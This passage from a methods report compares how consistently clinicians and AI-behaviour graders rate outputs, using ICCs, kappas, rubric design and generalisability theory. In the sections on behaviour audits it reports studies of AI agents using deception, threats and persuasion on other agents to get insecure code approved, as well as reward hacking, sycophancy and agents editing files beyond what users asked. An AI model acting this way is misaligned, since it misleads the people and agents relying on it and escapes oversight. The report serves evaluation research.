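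Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, also gave graders a reference answer. Two AI models recommended treatment for 65 patients with a rare tumour of the digestive tract. Five doctors then rated, from 1 to 5, how closely each recommendation matched a hospital tumour board's decision. The ICC for their ratings was 0.929.

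The paper doesn't specify whether this ICC is for one grader or for the average of five. If it is for the average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.72 for a single grader. Graders also discussed any scores that differed by more than one point, and the ICC would be too high if the researchers calculated it after those discussions.

A reference answer makes the question easier but also narrower. The doctors only had to decide whether a recommendation matched the board's decision, not whether it was good advice. Eight of the 45 recommendations that scored 3 or lower fully followed the German treatment guidelines, so graders can agree that a recommendation doesn't match the board's decision and still think it is reasonable.

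However, graders can agree closely without a reference answer. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three leading specialists in rare lymphatic diseases rated 175 answers about those diseases from 1 to 5 on accuracy alone. They had no answer key, but their single-rater ICC was 0.852. The seven AI models also differed greatly in accuracy, with GPT-4 averaging 4.77 and the others between 2.64 and 3.53.

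The published figures allow a rough comparison of these specialists with the three psychiatrists, who also used a five-point scale. The first two rows of the table show standard deviations in points.

| | Psychiatrists | Rare-disease specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores for the same answer | about 0.8 | about 0.5 |
| Real differences between answers | about 0.5 | about 1.2 |
| ICC, one grader | 0.27 | 0.85 |

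The psychiatrists were less consistent, but the answers they rated also varied much less in quality. If those answers had varied as much as the ones about rare diseases, the psychiatrists' ICC would have been about 0.7. If the specialists had rated answers that varied as little as those on mental health, their ICC would have been about 0.5. So the gap between 0.27 and 0.85 seems to come more from the range of quality than from the graders' consistency. This calculation assumes that graders would be equally consistent with either set, which may not be true, since a badly wrong answer is easier to recognise.

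The same clinicians can agree more on one kind of judgment than on another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians' agreement on whether AI answers to clinical questions were correct averaged an alpha of 0.598. When they rated the difficulty of a subset of the questions, alpha was only 0.208.

### Fifteen counselling experts and their average

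Kiuchi and colleagues published ICCs for both single graders and averages. They had AI models play both counsellor and client in 18 conversations in Japanese. Fifteen experts, most with at least ten years of counselling experience, read transcripts and rated the counsellor from 1 to 5 on skills used in motivational interviewing. The five scores were for encouraging the client to talk about change, softening "sustain talk" (the client's arguments for staying the same), partnership, empathy and overall quality.

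| Score | ICC, one grader | Published ICC, average | ICC for the average of nine graders (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four other scores | 0.20–0.26 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | about 0.2 |

The single-grader figures show that, on every score, at least 74% of the variance in one expert's ratings did not come from real differences between the conversations. The published averages alone would suggest that the experts mostly agreed, except about sustain talk.

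The published averages also seem to be calculated for a panel of 15 graders, since the Spearman-Brown formula gives the same values with that number. But each transcript had only eight to ten graders, with a median of nine. Kiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the averages don't directly describe the reliability of their panel's scores. The last column gives a more realistic estimate.

The experts probably disagreed about sustain talk partly because they saw so little of it. They described the simulated clients as compliant and repetitive, with little resistance to change. If a client never argues against change, one expert may give the counsellor a middling score because the skill wasn't needed, while another may give a high score because nothing went wrong. More realistic clients or a "not applicable" option would probably help more than adding graders, since at a single-grader ICC of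 0.03, it would take about 130 experts to produce an average score with a reliability of 0.80.

The experts also had no joint training in how to use the scales, because Kiuchi and colleagues wanted to represent general professional opinion. They note that in earlier studies, agreement on some of these skills was only fair even after about 40 hours of training.

### Usual practice

Most studies of medical AI use far fewer graders. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025 in which people evaluated AI answers about health. The review shows how researchers usually obtain their grades, but it didn't collect coefficients of agreement between graders. "Reliability" in the title refers to whether the AI can be trusted.

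Of the 71 studies, 22 had only one or two graders and another 25 had three to five. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. A five-point scale was the most common format, used in 24 studies. In 23 studies, the researchers used their own rubric, and only two studies used an established instrument alone. Five studies didn't define the qualities graders were supposed to judge.

When researchers write their own rubrics, their results are hard to compare, because the same word can mean different things. Yang, Ko and Woo found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. The limitation researchers reported most often was their graders' subjectivity.

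Small panels are adequate when clinicians check answers against a detailed key, as the diagnosis study shows, but they are much less reliable for broad judgements. The three psychiatrists had an ICC of 0.27 for a single grader. At that level of agreement, averaging two clinicians' grades would give a reliability of 0.42, and averaging five would give 0.65.

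## How does clinical grading differ from open-ended judgement of a model's behaviour?

Clinical graders tend to agree more than people making open-ended judgements of a model's behaviour, partly because clinical grading is more structured. A psychiatrist rating a patient's depression for a drug trial usually works from a standard scale and has practised on cases that experts have already scored. Someone deciding from a transcript whether an AI model was deceptive, manipulative or careless often has little more than a definition of each word. But structure also limits what graders can report.

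### How clinical grading works

The Hamilton scale for depression shows the usual procedure. Its items cover symptoms during the past week, such as low mood, poor sleep and guilt, and each score has a description. According to *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy*, a patient scores 0 for guilt if it is absent, 1 for self-reproach, 2 for rumination over past errors, 3 for delusions of guilt and 4 for hearing accusatory voices. Interviewers don't have to decide what "moderate guilt" means, though two of them may still disagree about whether a patient who keeps mentioning an old mistake is reproaching herself or ruminating.

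A structured interview helps interviewers collect the same information. *A structured interview guide for global impressions* (Targum, Houser and colleagues, 2013) describes a guide for rating how ill a psychiatric patient is overall, from 1 to 7. The interviewer writes down the relevant symptoms, how they currently affect the patient's life, and anything that might distort the rating, such as a recent loss. This takes about ten minutes.

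Interviewers also practise on cases with known scores. For *The synchronized trial on expectant mothers with depressive symptoms by omega-3 PUFAs*, five raters in Japan and Taiwan scored a video of someone acting as a patient, and the researchers compared their scores with an expert's "gold standard". Because the expert's score is also a human judgement, matching it doesn't show that a rater's score is right. Some programmes add a certification exam. The graders of mathematics lessons described earlier had all passed one, yet their scores correlated only weakly.

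Graders' standards can drift during a long study, so researchers repeat the checks. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of a Smartphone App–Led Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, an expert reviewed 20 of 106 Hamilton assessments, and the ICC for a single rater was 0.91. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting standard, gives an example in which an expert settles disagreements between nurses and doctors. This produces one final score, so researchers have to measure agreement before the expert settles the disagreements.

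### Does structure raise agreement?

The best before-and-after comparison is about drug side effects. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, asked two doctors and four pharmacists whether a drug had caused the reaction in each of 63 suspected cases. The six raters first used their own judgement to rate each case "definite", "probable", "possible" or "doubtful". Six weeks later, they rated the same cases with a scale that gives points for each kind of evidence.

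| | Own judgement | With the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (range) | 38–63% | 83–92% |
| Kappa (range) | 0.21–0.40 | 0.69–0.86 |
| ICC | 0.49 | 0.92 |

Assessors using the scale answer questions such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug (2 points if so, −1 if not) and whether it improved when the patient stopped taking the drug (1 point). The total determines the category, so assessors no longer have to decide how much each piece of evidence should count.

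The assessors had seen the cases before, and no group judged them a second time without the scale, so familiarity may explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the improvement was very large and the ICC was still 0.87 in a later retest.

Other assessors have agreed less when using the same scale. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011), seven assessors applied it to two sets of 40 suspected reactions, mostly in children, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.44. The scale may not suit children's records well. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were each answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time.

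The scale also leaves room for judgement. It subtracts a point if something other than the drug could have caused the reaction and adds two if nothing else could. If one assessor thinks an infection might explain a rash and another doesn't, their totals differ by three points.

Gallagher and colleagues replaced the scale with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of questions. With it, kappa was 0.60 on the second set of 40 cases. The assessors' published verdicts show where the improvement came from.

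| | Naranjo scale | Liverpool flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible" | 32% | 24% |
| "Probable" | 66% | 29% |
| "Definite" | 1% | 48% |
| Raw agreement (calculated) | about 74% | about 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance (calculated) | about 54% | about 36% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The assessors gave the same verdict almost equally often with both tools. Kappa rose because the flowchart spread the cases over more categories, which made agreement by chance less likely. The wider spread is a benefit if the categories are right, since the Naranjo scale had failed to label as "definite" some reactions that every investigator thought were definite. However, serious disagreements, such as "possible" against "definite", also became more common, occurring between 14 of the 21 pairs of assessors with the flowchart and four with the scale.

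Reviewers of hospital records also agree more when they use explicit criteria. Staff at nine English hospitals judged the quality of care from patients' records, first giving an overall rating from 1 to 10 and then checking the records against more than 30 criteria drawn mainly from clinical guidelines. When members of the same profession reviewed the same record, the ICC was 0.46–0.52 for overall ratings and 0.61–0.88 for the share of criteria met. Some of that gain comes from combining many answers into one score, as with rubric totals. Across 26 papers on medical record review, agreement was also higher with explicit criteria. It was higher for outcomes than for processes, as it was for web-agent runs.

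The evidence that structure helps is weaker for psychiatric ratings. Two interviewers separately used the guide by Targum and colleagues with the same patients on the same day. Their scores were identical 69% of the time and otherwise differed by one point, with an ICC of 0.77. But no comparison group worked without the guide, and the lead author founded the company that produced the guide. *Reliability of diagnosis in older psychiatric patients using the structured clinical interview* reports kappas of 0.70 for major depression and 0.77 for anxiety disorders, also without an unstructured comparison.

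Graders can disagree even when they use a structured tool. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers used a tool to judge whether doctors could have avoided the drug reaction in each of 50 cases. Their overall kappa was only 0.31, and kappa for pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.12 to 0.75. To call a reaction avoidable, a reviewer has to decide what a competent doctor should have done. Reviewers who disagree about that will give different answers even if they follow the tool correctly.

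### Judging persuasion and deception from a transcript

Graders making open-ended judgements of AI behaviour face similar problems, often without the training that clinical graders receive. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents can influence one another. In most of their scenarios, one agent sought approval for something that broke the rules, such as code with a security flaw, and another agent decided whether to approve it. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and machine judges labelled what it did.

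To check the labels, the researchers recruited 247 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. The recruits graded 300 transcripts, 53 of which went to two graders each. They had done similar work before. They received written definitions, a worked example and a guided tour of the screen, but no practice on cases with known answers.

In the blind part, the graders first read the conversation and answered up to four yes-or-no questions about it. In the informed part, they then saw each of the machine judges' findings, with the relevant quotation, and said whether it was correct. The table compares the two graders' answers on the same transcript.

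| | Answers compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind questions** | 198 | 68% | 0.27 |
| Did the agent try to persuade? | 53 | 58% | 0.17 |
| Did it make a threat? | 53 | 77% | 0.39 |
| Did it refuse its instructions? | 53 | 66% | 0.08 |
| Did it offer to change the proposal? | 39 | 72% | 0.09 |
| **Informed checks of findings** | 397 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Persuasion techniques | 208 | 75% | 0.19 |
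| Coercion | 39 | 77% | 0.29 |
| False claims | 108 | 77% | 0.01 |
| The agent's own report of whether it lied | 42 | 81% | −0.04 |

In total, the graders agreed on 437 of 595 answers, or 73%. With about 50 transcripts per question, the margin of error on each blind kappa is roughly ±0.3, so we can't conclude that graders recognise threats more consistently than persuasion.

In the informed part, most of the agreement between graders came from both accepting the machine judges' findings. The published agreement and kappa imply that each grader rejected about 67 of the 397 findings, but that both rejected only about 20 of them. Two graders would therefore produce quite different lists of the machine judges' errors.

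In the blind part, graders agreed more often with the machine judges (75%) than with each other (68%). This could happen if individual graders make many independent mistakes. Two people who are each right 80% of the time will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A machine judge would have to be right about 92% of the time to agree with each of them 75% of the time. On these assumptions, when two graders agree, the machine judge should give the same answer 87% of the time, close to the actual 84%. If the assumptions hold, using the majority verdict of three graders would raise accuracy from 80% to about 90%.

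More graders would not resolve differences in how people and machine judges read the rubric. Smith and colleagues examined 48 cases in which graders had disagreed with a machine judge, prioritising those in which both graders had rejected its verdict. These cases therefore don't show why graders disagreed with each other. Twelve of the 48 cases were clear errors by the machine judges. In six of these, the agent declined a request from the other agent or mentioned a limit on its role, and the machine judge counted this as refusing to follow its instructions.

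Nearly all of the other 36 disagreements came from ambiguity in the rubric. The machine judge counted an offer to change the proposal at any point in the conversation, but graders stopped counting such offers once the other agent had rejected the proposal. The graders' instructions may have encouraged this, because the instructions excluded offers made after the first agent had accepted a rejection. For three persuasion techniques, the rubric's examples were broader than its definitions. The machine judge tended to follow the examples, while the graders tended to follow the definitions, so they disagreed about whether "you already classified ..." was an attempt to exploit an earlier commitment.

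### Agreement in other behaviour audits

Graders can agree closely about an agent's behaviour when the question is narrow. For *Hippo* (2026), two people read 200 records of web agents that had passed an automatic test and judged whether each success was genuine or lucky. They disagreed on five. A machine judge agreed with the human labels in 94.3% of cases, excluding those on which people disagreed or couldn't decide.

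*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions that record observations about themselves, had two people judge whether a new observation added anything to the earlier ones. They had identical instructions but agreed on only 58 of 100 pairs. The choice of grader could more than double the study's main estimate, which was about a quarter with the machine judge's labels, a third with the labels both people agreed on, and between half and three-fifths with either person's labels alone.

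Other audits report only how well people agree with a machine judge. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested three machine judges that look for agents doing more than the user asked. A person who couldn't see the verdicts checked ten runs for each judge. One judge looked for agents that changed files when the user had only asked a question, and the person agreed with it on seven of the ten runs. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the person, who ignored edits that seemed unimportant although the rubric counted any edit. That is a fair reading of the rubric, but the person's idea of what counts as overeager may have been sensible.

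Studies that use automated audits can also report agreement between machine judges alone. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, uses one AI model to question another in a simulated setting and a third to score the transcript. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used it to run 1,500 audits of each version of a model and score how concerning the behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average scores ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three machine judges score such audits and found an alpha of 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and 0.75 for sycophancy. Two of the judges ranked the audits very similarly, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but their correlations with the third were only 0.60 to 0.73. Agreement among machine judges doesn't show that people would agree, particularly about sycophancy, where a grader has to decide when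 politeness becomes flattery.

### Comparing the two practices

| | Typical clinical grading | Typical open-ended judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Separate symptoms, with a description for each score | A broad quality, such as persuasion or sycophancy, with a definition and examples |
| Reference standard | Expert scores for practice cases | Source documents for factual claims, but usually nothing for motives |
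| Range of cases | Patients who meet a study's entry rules | Many ordinary conversations and few serious failures, unless researchers select the sample |
| Training | Practice, comparison with an expert, later checks | Written instructions, sometimes with a worked example |
| Consequence of error | A wrong diagnosis, or a wrong result in a drug trial | A wrong estimate of how often a model misbehaves |

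Clinicians can also ask follow-up questions, an advantage the table doesn't show. If a patient gives a vague answer about guilt, the interviewer can ask another question from a structured guide. Someone grading a finished transcript can't ask the model why it left out an important fact. Smith and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the influencing agent after each run whether it had said anything it believed to be false, but an agent that lied during the run may lie again.

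The range of cases graded can make agreement look better in either practice. Patients had to score at least 14 on the Hamilton scale to enter the trial reported in *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping*. Their scores ranged from 14 to 40 at the start and from 0 to 34 after treatment. An ICC calculated at the start would leave out mild cases, while one calculated after treatment would include them. Behaviour audits are affected more when failures are rare. Researchers often avoid this by selecting a balanced sample, as they did for *Hippo*, but agreement on such a sample may not hold in ordinary use.

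The consequences of an error depend on how people use the scores. On the Hamilton scale, one point can determine whether a patient qualifies for a trial. In a behaviour audit, a misread rubric item can bias the whole result. Smith and colleagues advise treating their refusal rates as upper limits because their machine judge miscounted refusals.

### Clinical procedure applied to chatbots

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) applies clinical grading methods to AI conversations to test how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. An AI model plays the user, and graders or a machine judge rate the conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI.

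The developers, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, tested agreement among clinicians twice. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a first round in which clinicians had limited training and used a rubric whose ratings were hard to tell apart. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues used a revised rubric and trained the clinicians more thoroughly.

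| | First round | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6 |
| Conversations | 75 | 90 |
| Rubric | Five broad ratings | Four ratings, reached through 30 specific items |
| Preparation | Limited training | Training and calibration, with checks after every 30 conversations |
| Pairs of ratings that differed | 57% | 17% (calculated) |
| Agreement corrected for chance | at most about 0.15 (estimated) | alpha 0.77 |

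Bentley and colleagues say that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time in the later study, meaning that the three clinicians weren't unanimous on 25% of judgements. Pairs of clinicians differed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%, which is the right figure to compare with the earlier 57%. The estimate of 0.15 for the first round comes from the published share of each rating. Clinicians chose the best rating 46% of the time and the worst 7%, so they would often have matched by chance.

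The improvement is impressive, but the rubric, the training, the clinicians and the conversations all changed between the two studies. Belli and colleagues plausibly credit the step-by-step questions with making ratings more consistent, but neither study had the same clinicians rate the same conversations with and without those questions. All six clinicians in the later study worked for Spring Health, and shared professional habits may have helped them agree. An outside panel using the same form would better test whether the method works for other clinicians.

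The 0.77 also combines all five dimensions, which can raise agreement in the same way as pooling rubric items. The machine judge gave its worst rating 98 times, 95 of them for asking about risk or guiding the user to human care. If clinicians rated similarly, some of their agreement came from chatbots being generally worse at these two tasks. However, the clinicians used all four ratings fairly often, so the figure doesn't come from nearly every conversation receiving the same score.

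Agreement depended on the clinicians' professions. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. When two clinicians agreed and one differed, the psychologist was the one who differed in only 7 of 113 cases, compared with about 38 expected by chance. By the same counts, the two counsellors or therapists disagreed about 24% of the time, while a psychologist and a counsellor or therapist disagreed about 14% of the time.

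The most common remaining disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between the best rating and the worst. The scoring rule makes this likely, because a single serious failure gives the whole dimension the worst rating. Suppose a dimension has six items, and a grader wrongly marks a failure on each one 3% of the time. The grader will mark down 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%, of flawless conversations. Two such graders will disagree on about 28% of flawless conversations, even though each grades 97% of the individual items correctly.

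Clinicians were most consistent when rating GPT-4o, the oldest of the three chatbots tested. Practice sessions had already suggested that longer, more complex replies were harder to rate consistently. Agreement (alpha) was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90, but each set of 30 used a different chatbot, so we can't tell whether the graders drifted or the later conversations were harder.

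The machine judge agreed with the clinicians' majority ratings at an alpha of 0.81, but close agreement about simulated conversations doesn't show that real ones would produce the same results. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at an average of 2.9 out of 5. Their ratings of how openly each user talked about suicidal thoughts matched the level the developers had specified only 36.5% of the time.

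Still, the result suggests that clinical procedure can work for AI conversations when the question is narrow. The clinicians using VERA-MH answered questions such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, while the three psychiatrists discussed earlier, whose pooled alpha was 0.15, rated broader qualities such as empathy.

### What a narrow rubric leaves out

Graders using a narrow rubric may agree because it leaves out behaviour that nobody foresaw. Suppose a chatbot handles a suicidal user well but falsely promises that nobody else can read the conversation. The published summary of the VERA-MH rubric has no item for this, so every grader could give the best rating on every dimension. The machine judge also stops checking a dimension once it finds a failure. That failure determines the rating, but any others on that dimension go unrecorded.

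Smith and colleagues had to make a similar choice about deception. They counted only false statements that they could check, and left out misleading omissions and hidden intentions. This makes the question more precise, but an agent that misleads another by withholding a crucial fact would not count as deceptive. Even with this narrower definition, agreement on false claims was close to chance (kappa 0.01).

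The earlier model of missed failures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 40 of 100 conversations contain harmful behaviour, and a rubric covers the kind that occurs in 30 of them. Graders with the rubric notice 90% of the harm it covers and none of the rest. Graders without a rubric notice 60% of each kind. All graders work independently and raise no false alarms.

| | With the rubric | Without a rubric |
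|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught by one grader | 27 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Caught by at least one of two graders | about 30 | about 34 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Graders agree much more when they use the rubric, but two graders without it catch more of the harm. At these detection rates, a single grader without the rubric does better if the rubric misses more than a third of harmful conversations. For two graders, the threshold is about 15%. In practice, nobody knows how much a rubric misses until someone looks for harm without using it.

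Defenders of rubrics can reply that open review finds new problems, which a later version of the rubric can then measure. For example, Gallagher and colleagues used their clinical judgement to see that the Naranjo scale couldn't reach "definite" in cases that everyone thought were definite, such as fever with a low white blood cell count that recurred during repeated chemotherapy. They wrote new questions for the Liverpool tool to correct this. The developers of VERA-MH also asked clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts to comment on their rubric before revising it.

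This reply is persuasive only if open review continues after the rubric is in use. Reviewers can combine the two methods on the same cases. The *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* has reviewers of hospital records write short judgements in their own words, identify any errors, and rate overall quality on a five-point scale. It plans to cover 4,000 records, with 800 reviewed twice to measure agreement. Evaluators of AI behaviour could similarly end a rubric with an open question and have some graders read a sample of transcripts before seeing any rubric items.

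New items also need testing on new cases, because people who wrote an item after discussing a set of transcripts already know how it applies to those transcripts. Gallagher and colleagues found a kappa of 0.51 for their first draft, then revised it and got 0.27 and 0.13 on two further sets of ten cases. After another revision, the final version reached 0.60 on 40 new cases, but the seven assessors had designed it themselves.

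## How can a study separate the effect of format from that of graders and items?

To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to show the same outputs in every format to randomly assigned graders who all use the same rubric. Comparing published papers can't replace such an experiment, because papers that use different formats also differ in their outputs, graders, rubrics, training and share of failures. Collecting more papers would help only if format varied independently of those factors. It may not, since researchers who hire specialists may also be more willing to give them long transcripts.

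Even when a study uses the same material in both formats, the effect of format can be hard to separate from differences between graders. In *Effects of observation mode on ratings of teaching quality in secondary mathematics classrooms* (Jentsch, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024), trained graders scored 30 German lessons both live and from video. Live scores were lower for classroom management and higher for how much the lesson made students think. Reliability was similar in both formats except for classroom management, where live scores were more reliable. But four of the six graders worked mostly live and the other two mostly from video. The researchers adjusted the average scores for each grader's strictness, but this adjustment can't show whether the difference in reliability came from the format or from the graders.

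Timing can cause the same problem. Jentsch and colleagues describe an earlier study of 82 American classrooms in which scores from video were slightly higher than live scores. The graders watched the videos about 100 days later, and the researchers attributed the difference to the graders' greater experience rather than to the format.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every output appears in every format. Radiologists compare scanning techniques this way. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the same radiologists often read the same patients' images with each technique, in random order. They often wait at least a month between readings of the same case so they are less likely to remember it.

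For AI outputs, it is safer if no grader sees the same output twice. A grader may well remember for more than a month that an agent ordered the wrong medicine, and someone who has read the transcript will know what the summary leaves out. Researchers can avoid repeat viewings by dividing the outputs into sets, assigning graders to teams at random, and rotating the teams through the formats so that each team grades a different set in each one.

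| | Transcript | Screenshots | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output set A | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
| Output set B | Team 3 | Team 1 | Team 2 |
| Output set C | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 1 |

Every team grades in all three formats, so a strict team lowers the scores in each. At least two members of a team must score each output independently so that their agreement can be measured.

When teams are fixed, one unusual team can distort the results for a whole set. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that giving separate batches to separate groups of graders increased the variance of the data, so researchers needed more scores to detect a difference between AI models. A better version of the design draws new graders at random for each output and assigns each grader to one format.

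Experience with one format can also affect how people grade in another. Someone who learns from transcripts that an agent exaggerates may become suspicious of its summaries. If each grader completes the formats in a random order, researchers can check for this by analysing only the first format each person used. Alternatively, each grader can work in a single format. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* used both arrangements. Four radiologists read the same cases with and without the contrast images, while four others read the MRI scans. Separate groups prevent experience from carrying over, but the study needs more graders because differences between the groups no longer cancel out.

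The rubric must have the same wording in every format and include an option for "the evidence doesn't show this". Researchers should report how often graders choose this option, because a format could produce high agreement by leaving everyone unable to answer.

Finally, the study needs a reference verdict on each output from experts who have all the evidence, including the transcript, the screenshots and the finished files. *G4 & the balanced metric family*, a paper on testing medical devices, describes the common practice of keeping these experts separate from the people being tested. In the mammography study, the reference was a tissue sample or at least 24 months of follow-up. For an agent's work, the experts might open the spreadsheet and look up the fares. Researchers could then report, for each format, what share of failures graders caught and how often they marked good work as a failure.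 These figures would show whether a summary helps graders judge correctly or makes them all miss the same failures. For subjective items such as tone, there may be no correct verdict, in which case the study could only measure agreement.

### Splitting the variance

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, extends the intraclass correlation to several sources of variation at once. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, recommend it for classroom observation because agreement rates account for only one source of variation, the graders. They had nine graders score the same 24 lessons, three from each of eight teachers, and estimated how much of the variation came from teachers, lessons, graders and combinations of these. Evaluations of AI systems have a similar structure, so a system's average score could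 be unreliable if it attempted only three tasks, even if graders agreed on every run.

A study of format has four main sources of variation: outputs, graders, items and formats. Variation also comes from interactions, where the effect of one source depends on another.

| Source of variation | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Output | Some outputs are better than others |
| Grader | Some graders are stricter overall |
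| Item | Some rubric items are harder to satisfy |
| Format | Scores are higher overall in one format |
| Output × grader | A grader likes particular outputs more than other graders do |
| Output × item | Outputs have different strengths |
| Output × format | Some outputs look better in one format, such as a run whose summary omits its main error |
| Grader × item | A grader is strict about some items and lenient about others |
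| Grader × format | A change of format makes some graders stricter than others |
| Item × format | A format lowers scores on some items more than on others |
| Combinations of three or four sources, and random error | For example, one grader finds the decisive line in a transcript and another misses it |

None of these rows directly shows whether graders agree more in one format. A single analysis of all the scores assumes that graders are equally consistent in every format, which is what the study is supposed to test. Researchers therefore need to estimate the variances separately for each format and compare them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this with two types of scorer instead of two formats. It analysed two human graders' scores for essays by 30 students separately from those of seven AI models.

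Because no grader sees an output twice, some effects can't be separated. If Ana sees only a run's transcript and scores the run lower than everyone else does, researchers can't tell whether she dislikes the run or only its transcript. They also need repeated scores to separate an interaction from random error, as the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter explains. The HealthBench grades had the same limitation, which is one reason Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain 81.8% of the variance. Researchers could estimate the random error by having some graders rescore a few outputs in the same format after a long delay.

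### A worked example

Suppose graders score outputs on ten items, from transcripts or from summaries. The variances below are invented.

| Variance component | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Output × item | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output × grader | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Output × grader × item, with random error | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grader | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Grader × item | 0.10 | 0.10 |

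An output's score is its average over the ten items. Because the rubric is fixed, an output's particular strengths are part of its true score, so the true variance is 0.30 + 0.50/10 = 0.35 in both formats. If each output has n₁ graders and the rubric has n₂ items, the reliability of the ranking of outputs is:

reliability = true variance / [true variance + σ²(output × grader)/n₁ + σ²(output × grader × item, error)/(n₁ × n₂)]

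For one grader, the reliability is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.58 with transcripts and 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.78 with summaries. If outputs must reach a fixed pass mark, differences in strictness also count as error. They add 0.04 + 0.10/10 = 0.05 to the denominator, which lowers the reliabilities to 0.54 and 0.70.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's version of the formula treats items as a sample from a larger set that researchers could have used. It counts the output × item variance as error because the outputs' relative scores would change with different items. This lowers the reliability for one transcript reader from 0.58 to 0.50.

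Researchers can use the same variances to plan an evaluation. With three transcript readers per output, the reliability of the ranking rises from 0.58 to 0.81. Doubling the rubric to 20 similar items raises it only to 0.62, because more items don't reduce the output × grader variance of 0.15. A team with these results should add graders before writing more items.

The output × format interaction shows whether scores from the two formats measure the same thing. Suppose each format has a true variance of 0.35, of which 0.21 is common to both formats and 0.14 is specific to that format. The true scores from transcripts and summaries then correlate at 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60. A single summary reader's scores would correlate with the true transcript scores at 0.60 × √0.78 = 0.53, while a single transcript reader's would correlate at √0.58 = 0.76. Summary readers would agree with each other more, but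 their scores would predict the true transcript scores less well. The reference verdicts would show whether transcripts are the better guide to the quality of the work.

### How many outputs are enough?

Estimates of agreement are imprecise unless the sample is large. When two graders score n outputs, the standard error of kappa is approximately:

SE(κ) = √[Aₒ(1 − Aₒ)/n] / (1 − Aₑ)

If raw agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.60. With 106 outputs, the number of web-agent runs that Browserbase's graders scored, the standard error is 0.039 / 0.5 = 0.078, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.15. The margin for the difference between two such independent kappas is √2 times as large, or about ±0.22, because both contain error.

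| Outputs per format | Margin for one kappa | Margin for the difference between two formats | Difference the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | ±0.15 | ±0.22 | 0.31 |
| 400 | ±0.08 | ±0.11 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | ±0.05 | ±0.07 | 0.10 |

If the true kappas were 0.60 for transcripts and 0.70 for summaries, a study with 106 outputs per format would probably not detect the difference. Grading the same outputs in both formats helps a little, because some outputs are hard to grade in any format. If disagreements in the two formats correlated at 0.3, the margin of error on the difference for 400 outputs would shrink from 0.11 to about 0.09.

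A rubric with many items doesn't remove the need for many outputs. Ten items on each of 106 outputs give 1,060 pairs of scores, but a grader who misunderstands an output may disagree with the other grader on several of its items. If disagreements on items from the same output correlate at 0.2, the 1,060 pairs carry as much information as about 380 independent ones. Researchers should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole outputs, not individual scores.

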